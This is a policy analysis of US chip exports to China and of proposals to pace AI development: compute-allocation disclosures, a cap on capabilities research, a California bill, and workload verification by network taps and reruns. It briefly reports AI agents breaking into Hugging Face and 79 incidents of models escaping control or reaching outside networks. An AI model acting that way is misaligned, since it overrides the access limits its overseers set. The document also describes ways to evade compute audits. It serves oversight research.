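Lutnick said that the US should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding its best ones. Most AI developers write programs with Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, argued that export bans would give Huawei a protected home market, which it could use to grow and then compete abroad.

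Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a similar case and put China's potential market at about $50 billion a year. He argued that this revenue would fund research in the United States and that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones. Trump called the H20 obsolete, which was fair with respect to its arithmetic performance, but its memory was faster than that of the H100, which data centres around the world were still using.

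Supporters and opponents of a ban could accept the same facts about the H20 and still disagree about whether Huawei could make enough good chips to replace it. Supporters thought Huawei could not, so a ban would reduce China's total computing capacity. Opponents thought it could, or soon would, so Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers and a ban would achieve little else.

### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's reports to investors make it possible to compare the same products under different policies:

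| Quarter | US policy | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 allowed until April | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| August to October 2025 | H20 allowed under licence | About $50 million of H20s |
| August to October 2026 | H200 allowed under licence | $2.4 billion of licensed chips |

The April 2025 licence requirement prevented Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s in the first of these quarters, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. Lifting the control brought back hardly any of the lost business, because Beijing's attitude had changed by then.

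The $2.4 billion in 2026 is larger, but it equals only about 4 per cent of what Nvidia earned from all its products in the same quarter a year earlier. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the whole amount, the government received about $600 million.

That sales figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips reported in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's July statement suggests that most of the stockpile arrived later. Nvidia may have recorded many of the chips as sales to server makers elsewhere, or the Hong Kong number, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

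Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is twice the $17 billion that Nvidia earned in China from all its products in the year to January 2025.

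The 2023 rule is less strict for graphics cards. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker has neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. If the RTX Pro 5500 qualifies, 3 million of them could match the arithmetic throughput of 900,000 H100s. Three internet companies presumably do not need that many cards for graphics alone. Because the exemption does not depend on how the buyer uses the chips, it could allow the export of a great deal of inference capacity.

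### Whether Huawei could replace the H20

Industry analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, the press reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Analysts estimated that the 910C could perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second and had 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

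The table converts these numbers into H100 equivalents, first by arithmetic performance and then by bandwidth. It counts all of Huawei's 2025 production as 910Cs, which overstates Huawei's total because some of its chips were weaker.

| Chips | Equivalent H100s by arithmetic | Equivalent H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 160,000 | 190,000 |
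| 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | 470,000 | 570,000 |
| 600,000 H200s | 600,000 | 860,000 |

Huawei's maximum output for 2025 could have fully replaced the arithmetic capacity of the million H20s, but less than a sixth of their memory bandwidth. A single 910C has more than five times the H20's TPP, so the US rule had left Nvidia with a chip that was worse than the Chinese alternative for training but better for generating long answers. Part of the dispute over whether Huawei's chips can replace the H20 arises because people have different uses in mind.

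For inference, the supporters of control had the stronger argument in 2025. Chinese companies could not have replaced the H20s quickly, and the limits on HBM made it harder for Huawei to catch up. Huawei had a stock of foreign memory from before the ban and has since designed its own, but the first Ascend 950 to use Huawei's memory has only half the 910C's bandwidth. Some of that drop may be deliberate, since Huawei meant this version mainly for processing prompts.

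The argument is weaker for 2026. If Huawei met its production plan, its output that year would have had about half the memory bandwidth of a million H20s, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. But the planned chips may not all have been made and put to use, and the tripling in the price of H200 servers suggests that Chinese chips had not met demand by October.

According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. The US rule of 2023 had kept the best training chips from China but let through a chip suited to inference, the work that China's government was now reserving as far as it could for its own manufacturers.

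That weakens Lutnick's argument about dependence, though the argument still partly holds for training, where AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's software makes the H200 particularly useful. Running a finished model usually takes less specialised software than training one, so companies can change suppliers more easily for inference, the market the H20 suited best. But the change came at least partly from government pressure, and the orders for graphics cards suggest that many companies would choose Nvidia if they could.

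### How much inference China can run

DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of how many chips a large service needs. In March 2025 the company reported that its models had processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours, using about 1,800 H800s on average. In total, that is about 430 million tokens per chip per day. When generating output, each eight-chip server produced about 14,800 tokens a second.

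China's National Data Administration said that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025. At DeepSeek's rate per chip, that would have taken about 70,000 H800s. The true number was certainly higher, because DeepSeek runs its models unusually efficiently, it had saved results for more than half of its input tokens, and a service needs spare chips for busy hours. Even if the average company were one-fifth as efficient, 350,000 H800s would have been enough.

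H20s are slower than H800s at processing prompts, but a million of them could probably have covered most of this demand. A complete ban on the H20 from the beginning might therefore have made AI services in China scarcer and more expensive. A ban that began in April 2025, when companies already had their chips, could not have affected ordinary use much that year.

The case for control gets stronger as use grows. By the same official figures, daily use had risen 300-fold in a year and a half. Another tenfold increase would require 700,000 H800s even at DeepSeek's efficiency, and more if agents and long reasoning replaced short chats. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could process more than 250 trillion tokens a day even if each only matched one of DeepSeek's H800s. That is over eight times the national daily total for mid-2025. These H200s work out to about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute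 as estimated in May 2026.

These comparisons are rough because they count tokens from models of very different sizes. They also provide little information about reinforcement learning, because companies do not report how many tokens they use for it. A company short of chips can serve fewer customers and keep more chips for training its next model, so a shortage of inference capacity may not slow its research at first.

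Chinese companies can also use chips located outside China. James reports that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. A company can use a foreign data centre to train models or to answer customers at home, since the text of an answer takes only a moment to send. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were operating data centres abroad with controlled chips. Keeping H200s out of mainland China protects the market for Huawei's chips, but as long as Chinese companies can run H200s elsewhere, it reduces their total inference capacity by much less than one would conclude from the import figures.

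## Disclosing and capping how AI companies divide their compute

An AI company can use the same chips to answer customers, run experiments or train its next model. Training-compute thresholds apply only to the compute used to train each model. In the second half of 2026, researchers and California politicians proposed rules for all of a company's compute. The leading developers would publish how they divide it, and a regulator would limit the share they use to make AI more capable.

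### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to research, experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Research and development was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025.

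For 2026, an AI company's total compute is easier to estimate than how the company divides it. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s in May 2026, if its share of the world's AI compute had not changed since the end of 2025. Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours, which a company with two million H100s could repeat in about five days. If the company did one such run in a year, a regulator who knew only the size of that run could account for about 1.4 per cent of the company's compute for the year.

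### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to find out about the rest. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, and they call the first half of their plan "verified compute allocation disclosures". It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours.
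2. It sorts the jobs by purpose, converts different kinds of chip into a common unit such as the H100, and estimates how much of its capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

The log's contents depend on the job. For research, the company records who owns the job and which code and datasets it uses. One sample entry is a training run of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, listed with its owner, script and dataset. When a model runs for customers or staff, the company records the model, how many tokens it processed and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised not to store that user's data.

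The log also links jobs to one another. If an AI agent starts an experiment, their log entries refer to each other. An auditor can then follow a chain of work even if no person started most of it.

The main division in step 2 is between "capabilities" compute and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute broadly, as any compute that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes training, experiments with new algorithms, producing and filtering data, and running models inside the company to support any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has assigned to the other category.

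To make cheating harder, each report would describe about 30 of the projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose 10 per cent of the compute in that category is really used to make models more capable. The chance that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabelled is then 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent is mislabelled, the chance is about 45 per cent for a single report, but close to 100 per cent over a year of fortnightly reports. This works only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

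Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements would have serious consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires and moving later to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them, but a chief executive who is liable for the numbers has a strong reason to check them internally before publishing.

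They also argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have much more to gain by evading it. With extra auditing measures, they think the error could stay at about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total compute, the owner of two million H100s could misreport 120,000 of them, enough for four training runs a year on the scale of Grok 4. An error of that size would hardly affect an estimate of whether research takes a fifth or two-thirds of the total, but it would matter a lot in enforcing a legal limit of 15 per cent.

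### Moving compute from research to customers

The second half of the plan is to shift compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with two invented disclosures:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Reallocated |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other output | 19% | 51% |
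| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, including customer work that feeds into training, falls from 66 to 20 per cent. The first column looks realistic, although its figures were not measured at any company. Research and development of both kinds comes to 68 per cent, close to Epoch's estimate of about 70 per cent for OpenAI in 2024.

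In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI does so much of the research on AI that progress speeds up sharply.

A simple calculation shows why a cap of that size might buy about that much time, and what the answer depends on. Going from 66 to 15 per cent leaves researchers with less than a quarter of the compute they would have had. But the company's total keeps growing, so they reach any given amount of compute later instead of never. The lag is

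- years of delay = log(old share ÷ new share) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If the company's total compute triples every year, the lag is log 4.4 ÷ log 3 years, or about 16 months. The lag is about 26 months if total compute doubles every year and about 13 months if it quadruples.

This is a delay in research compute, and the delay in progress could be longer or shorter. If researchers lack good ideas more than chips, they will lose less than the formula implies. They could also limit the loss by running smaller experiments or dropping the least promising ones. A company that serves two and a half times as many customers may earn more and buy chips faster, which would shorten the delay. The calculation also assumes that every leading developer obeys the cap, and that in January 2027 the explosion is still far enough away for a cap to delay it.

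Larsen and Dean do not think a year would be enough to make advanced AI safe. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement or MIRI's similar plan. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any one detail.

### Serving customers as the permitted use

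Some of the same people had published a blunter version of the idea in August. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options for domestic law:

- a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers
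- minimum shares, for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research
- a rule that companies may use a model to automate AI research only some months after they finish training it, perhaps nine
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company

The minimum shares would leave 5 per cent of compute for everything else, including training and idle chips, so they are much stricter than the 15 per cent cap that came three months later.

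These proposals treat inference differently from training-compute thresholds, which don't count inference at deployment, whether it serves a paying customer or the company's own researchers. A cap on capabilities research counts inference only if it is used for that research. A customer's agent can process a billion tokens without affecting the cap, but using the same model to help staff design its successor takes up part of the allowance.

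The cap would close several of the gaps described earlier. It would cover models that a company never releases. It would also count the compute used to train a large parent model, generate data with it and train a small model on that data against the same allowance, whereas the EU's method leaves the parent's training out of the small model's total. Kaplan objects that limits on pre-training loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning. This objection is much weaker against the cap, which would count a chip-hour of reinforcement learning the same as a chip-hour of pre-training.

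But the cap does nothing about what customers do with existing models, and it would give them more compute. In the reallocated example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 21 to 52 per cent. If the company used the increase to let models reason two and a half times as long, the effect would be similar to almost doubling pre-training, by Ord's rule of thumb. Hackers would benefit along with everyone else. The example does include some provision against the added misuse, since the classifiers' share of compute nearly triples.

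A cap on shares also leaves companies free to get more out of each chip. If better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many under the same cap. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure the models' capabilities, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and raise the minimum shares if progress was still too fast. Officials would then adjust the compute share according to its effect, as central banks do with interest rates.

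### Deciding what counts as research

Coding agents used inside the company are the hardest to classify. The same agent may repair the billing system and then rewrite the training software, and no one can tell the two jobs apart from the model used or the number of tokens. Transcripts would help, as would links between an agent and the experiments it starts, but there is no such link when an agent only gives a researcher a good idea.

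Agents also use very little compute compared with the work they direct. An H100 running at a tenth of full speed would need about 28 hours to process 50 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model. The sample training run in the log took 96,000 chip-hours on a faster chip. A cap on only the agents' own inference would hardly limit anything, because a company could run thousands of agents on a tiny fraction of its chips. To slow AI research, the cap also has to cover the experiments, including those that people design.

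Customers' conversations are also hard to classify, because a company may not know at the time whether it will train on them. Dean and Larsen count customer inference as capabilities compute if the company trains on the output or on a paraphrase of it. Without such a rule, a company could offer coding agents at a loss, collect the transcripts of successful work and report all of this compute as customer service. The rule is easy to apply when the data goes straight into training. But if the company decides to train on the transcripts six months later, it will already have published a dozen reports that understate its capabilities share, and would have to correct them.

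Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the company promises not to store their data. If the company keeps that promise, it can't train on their transcripts, but an auditor also can't read the transcripts to confirm that a customer did the work. A company could therefore disguise its own research as the work of such a customer. Auditors might catch this by checking who paid.

Safety research is hard to classify because much of it also makes models more useful. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can prevent accidents and improve the product. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research, so under a tight cap it would compete with training runs for chips. The August plan from Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish all of a safety project's code and results, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not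 have to judge whether the project was really about safety. Few companies would want to use the project's compute to make a discovery they had to share with competitors. But some safety work, such as finding ways to make a model help with an attack, is dangerous to publish, and each exception would weaken the rule.

A cap on internal inference could still leave room for thorough testing. Evaluations are a form of internal inference, so a company might claim that the cap prevented it from testing thoroughly. But on the same assumptions, 10,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each would take a 100-billion-parameter model about 280,000 H100-hours, or about eight minutes on two million chips.

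The shares also depend on how the company converts different chips into a common unit. In an extreme case, a company might have equal numbers of H100s and H20s, do all its research on the H100s and serve customers on the H20s. Research would then take 87 per cent of its compute if the chips are compared by arithmetic speed, but 46 per cent if they are compared by memory bandwidth. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios. Outsiders could then see when a company had chosen a ratio to skew its shares, but they still wouldn't know which ratio is right, so a regulator would probably have to set the ratios.

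Finally, a company can do research on chips missing from its log, for instance through a partner. Dean and Larsen count this and the mislabelling of research among the most worrying ways around the system, because both can happen without a direct lie. They propose that each company state explicitly that it does neither.

### The Bonta–Becker bill

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would turn much of this into law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring it. Becker had announced the bill on his website three days earlier, in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* describes it as the main bill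 in the legislature for slowing AI development.

The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls it the Keeping Human Control of AI Act and sets out its main provisions:

- Leading developers would report every month how much compute goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities.
- Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
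- The law would cap the share of compute that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every three months.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, but did not name them. Other outlets name and describe the bill differently. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act and mentions only a requirement that developers disclose how much compute they devote to safety research.

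It is not yet clear whether the cap would apply from the start. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), a later article in the same newspaper, The San Francisco Focal, describes the monthly reports as an ongoing requirement but the limits as emergency powers. According to the article, the Office of Emergency Services could use these powers only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make companies reserve some of their compute for reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models.

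A standing cap would slow companies down before anyone had shown that they were in danger of losing control. Emergency powers would burden companies less if the danger never came, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time, from monthly reports on a technology that might by then be changing within weeks. Both versions go further than the state's own November report, which recommended only that California be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

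Much of the bill's effect also depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. Larsen and Dean's cap covers all research that makes AI more capable. If California's cap covered only work that AI systems do with little human direction, companies could keep a researcher nominally in charge of each experiment and change little else.

The waiting period has a precedent. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a post in his technology newsletter, that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Dario Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every three months, 14 days is about a sixth of the time that each model is its best, and 90 days is all of it. Under the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested, its researchers would always be using models about three generations old. A waiting period is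 simpler to audit than a compute share because the auditor only has to check which model did the work.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports on a related package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney, and plans for emergency shutdowns. None of the bills had advanced past introduction by 8 December.

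### Objections to a state cap

The California bill may come too late to produce the delay Larsen and Dean estimated. If it passes in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the start date they assumed.

The number of companies covered matters too. Under a cap of 15 per cent, a lab outside the five that spent 66 per cent of its compute on research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, could match a covered company's research compute with less than a quarter as many chips. Investors might find such a lab attractive. The state would need to update its list of companies often, and even then could do little about developers with no business in California. A cap that counted only data centres in California would also achieve very little, because companies can train models elsewhere, as xAI did with Grok 4 in Memphis.

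Bonta responds to doubts about a state acting alone by saying that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and that he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. A federal law could still override California's.

The other familiar objection concerns competition with China. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American discoveries to steal. That holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying. Even if it does, the American lead would probably shrink during the slowdown, because Chinese companies would still be catching up with earlier American work. Lifland and colleagues want domestic limits to lead to international ones as early as possible.

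Bonta has also linked the bill to his November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI has since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. A cap on compute shares would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents used so little compute. The earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for all the agents equals about 33,000 H100-hours at a tenth of full speed, which a company with two million chips could supply in one minute. The independent evaluators might have done more good if they had been given access to the tests themselves as well as the compute records.

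## Tracking inference capacity and checking what chips run

A cap on research compute is hard to enforce unless outsiders know how many chips a company has and can check what they run. Governments and researchers have proposed counting capacity through reports on large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and chip registers. Researchers are also developing direct checks on what the chips run. One version, which gained support in 2026, would let data centres keep running approved models while all new training stops.

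### Counting capacity

Executive Order 14110, issued by the US in October 2023, required anyone who owned or acquired a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to tell the government its location and computing power. By the 8-bit figures given earlier, about 51,000 H100s would reach that threshold. At a tenth of full speed, they could process 50 million tokens per second with a 100-billion-parameter model. AISI allowed that many tokens for an entire hacking attempt.

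The reports would have shown officials an upper limit on the inference each large site could do, but not how much it did or whether the output went into training. Operations per second are also a poor guide to how fast a site can write long answers, because that speed also depends on memory bandwidth. Reaching the threshold would take about 338,000 H20s, which would have eight times the memory bandwidth of the 51,000 H100s needed to reach it.

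Smaller sites were exempt. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would have about twice the capacity of a reportable cluster, but their owner would not have had to report any of them. The exemption matters more for inference than for training, because a company can spread inference across many sites. The order also defined the threshold by capacity "for training AI", so the owner of a site built only for inference might have argued that the threshold did not apply. The requirement ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

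Cloud companies could report on their customers as well as their hardware. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US make them check who rents compute for advanced AI, much as banks must check who their clients are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

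In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference, Ansari (2026) explains why identity checks are harder to apply to inference than to training. Someone training a large model usually rents a lot of chips for a long time, so the cloud company knows who the customer is. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Monitoring every request also intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring every training run, and cloud companies cannot monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

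Identity checks would still show who had rented enough chips to run thousands of agents, which could help investigators after an incident. They would be less useful against someone who needs only a few hacking attempts that cost $10 each.

A register of chips could cover capacity that nobody rents out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, says that outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the policy plan at the centre of the AI 2040 scenario, applies this idea to an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips went to data centres open to inspection. Each country could then be confident that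 at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in such data centres.

The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of computing power. For a country with the equivalent of two million H100s, it would be the equivalent of 30,000. At a third of full speed, these chips could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and one of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. At a tenth of full speed, they could instead process 1.3 trillion tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model.

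So far the agreement exists only in the scenario, where the two countries reach it in 2029. Even a complete register would show only where the chips were.

### Letting data centres run approved models

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as mechanisms meant to establish that monitored compute runs only permitted models. It could support a worldwide pause on training. The alternative is training verification, which would check that training stayed within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui says this is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

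*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, says that tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to use. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what inspectors could do already. It argues that developers would find it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training if inspectors could examine hardware and research projects and question staff.

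### Rerunning a random sample

The usual proposal is to record what goes into and out of a data centre, then repeat a small part of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to make the record. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describe what happens to it afterwards. Together the steps are:

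1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. They calculate a hash of all the data that passes, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, while the operator keeps the data, because it contains business secrets and customers' conversations.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some records at random and the operator has to produce them. The hashes show whether the operator has changed anything.
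4. Computers with no outside connection run the declared model on the recorded prompts and compare the results with the recorded answers. They release only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The designs have several machines repeat the same calculations and check one another's results, which avoids relying on a chip that both sides trust. Such a chip would be hard to find if the two sides were the United States and China.

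Checking a random sample of outputs takes little compute. If 1 per cent of outputs did not come from the declared model, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. For a 100-billion-parameter model and answers of 1,000 tokens, the 300 reruns take 6 × 10^16 FLOP, about a minute's work for one H100 at full speed. Rerunning an answer can be faster than generating it, because the answer already exists and the chip can process all of its tokens together, as it does with a prompt.

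The number of checks needed depends on the share of outputs that are false, not on the total number of outputs. But in a service that gives a billion answers a day, 1 per cent is ten million answers. If only 10,000 answers were false, or one in 100,000, the verifier would need 300,000 checks to have the same chance of catching at least one. That would take one H100 about 17 hours.

These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false output. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a cheat who falsifies 1 per cent of outputs, and the verifier needs 600 checks to raise that chance back to 95 per cent.

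A matching rerun is also not enough to verify a declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the verifier must establish both that running the declared workload produces the claimed results and that there is no practical way to produce the declaration without running the workload. Reruns address the first requirement, but the second needs further rules, such as requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. Otherwise an operator could train a model in secret and declare it as an old one.

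Reruns also require the operator to reveal a lot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the need for access to code a major downside, even under arrangements meant to be secure. It warns that in some futures this code could be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

### Why honest results differ

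Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different numbers because chips round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, and a language model does billions of such additions for each token. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model chooses, and everything it writes afterward may then differ too.

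The verifier needs a tolerance because results vary slightly even between honest set-ups. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) requires hashes to match exactly, to show that nobody has altered the records, but recomputed numbers only have to be close. *DiFR* (2025) sets out how to decide what is close enough. The provider declares everything that affects the output: the weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the random seed used to choose tokens. The verifier scores each token with its own trusted copy of the model. It also scores tokens from several honest set-ups, pools those scores to find the normal range of variation, and flags only providers whose results fall outside it.

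Narrowing the tolerance leaves less room for cheating but leads to more false accusations. Suppose 1 per cent of honest outputs fail the check. In 300 checks, an honest operator will have about three failures on average, and one who falsifies another 1 per cent of outputs will have about six. But an honest operator will have six or more failures about one time in twelve, so six failures would be weak evidence of cheating. With 3,000 checks, the averages are about 30 and 60, which are easy to tell apart. The 300 checks in the usual example are therefore enough only if honest mismatches are very rare.

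### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a calculation followed certain rules, which a verifier can check without seeing the secret numbers it used. An operator could use one to show that a model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, which would remove much of the difficulty about code and trade secrets.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more compute than the calculation itself. Sampling helps here too. If a proof takes a million times as much compute as running the model, and the operator sets aside a thousandth as much compute for proofs as it uses for inference, it could prove one token in a billion. By the same formula, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified about three billion tokens. That is a small share of a large company's output, but half as many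 tokens as Anthropic's agents wrote for the whole Fermat proof.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the sampling idea to models of up to 70 billion parameters by dividing the calculation into chunks and proving some of them. The proofs cover a reference version of the model with fixed rules for rounding and choosing tokens, which may not match the version a company runs for customers. A proof can show that the declared model would have produced a certain answer, but it is "not evidence that an earlier native floating-point execution took place", so the data centre's chips may have been running a different model at the time. *A system overview* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, to use if they mature.

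### Computing outside the declared work

None of these methods detects undeclared chips. Even if a verifier checks every output from a monitored data centre and finds nothing wrong, an undeclared one could still be training a model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that hidden chips offer a way around nearly any restriction on AI research, including the audits of compute shares that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Finding them depends on factory records, inspectors and intelligence agencies.

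Declared chips with spare capacity can also do undeclared work. Physical limits on the speed of connections between chips could make this harder, because training a model across many chips moves much more data than inference does. If each parameter of a 100-billion-parameter model takes one byte, a full update is 100 gigabytes, while the text of a 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference. The company Amodo has built a prototype of such a limit and tested physical network taps.

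Another proposal is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a partly trained model cannot build up there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked under such measures, unless AI sped up the research. An agreement would therefore need a way to revise its limits.

Traffic between data centres is another difficulty. In a reply to Cankaya's outline of a verification system, one reader asked whether it would rule out training across several sites, since the verifier could not tell whether data leaving one site was going to unmonitored chips. The reader thought it might still work if every site were monitored and the hash of the data leaving one had to match the hash of the data entering another.

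### Whether to begin with inference

Plan A's supporters want to verify inference first and training later, according to Lui, partly because inference is simpler to verify. The verifier can compare outputs with a short list of approved models, whereas every training run produces something new, by methods that may be secret. The public could also keep using AI services during a pause, which would probably make it easier for governments to agree to one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that a data centre should be able to prove. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for pilot projects that start by adding inference-only checks to an existing site.

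AI companies have their own reasons to want some of this technology. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event page from the research group FAR.AI, notes that verifiable inference would help developers detect insiders tampering with a model. It would also let auditors check whether the model in use was the one that outside testers had evaluated. Nobody could easily check this when OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had previewed. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that would tie each output to a particular set of weights.

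Lui's essay, published on 1 December 2026, warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. She does not call it useless or want work on it to stop, and she does not argue for rushing into training verification.

Inference-only checks are most useful if governments agree to stop training altogether. If they agree only to limit it, they also need a way to check that limit. Even under a full halt, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in an approved model might need to retrain it. The agreement could allow exceptions for this, but verifiers would then have to check that the retraining did nothing else, which is training verification on a smaller scale. Inference-only checks could still be worth building first, provided that work on training verification does not wait until they are finished.

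### What more inference could do during a pause

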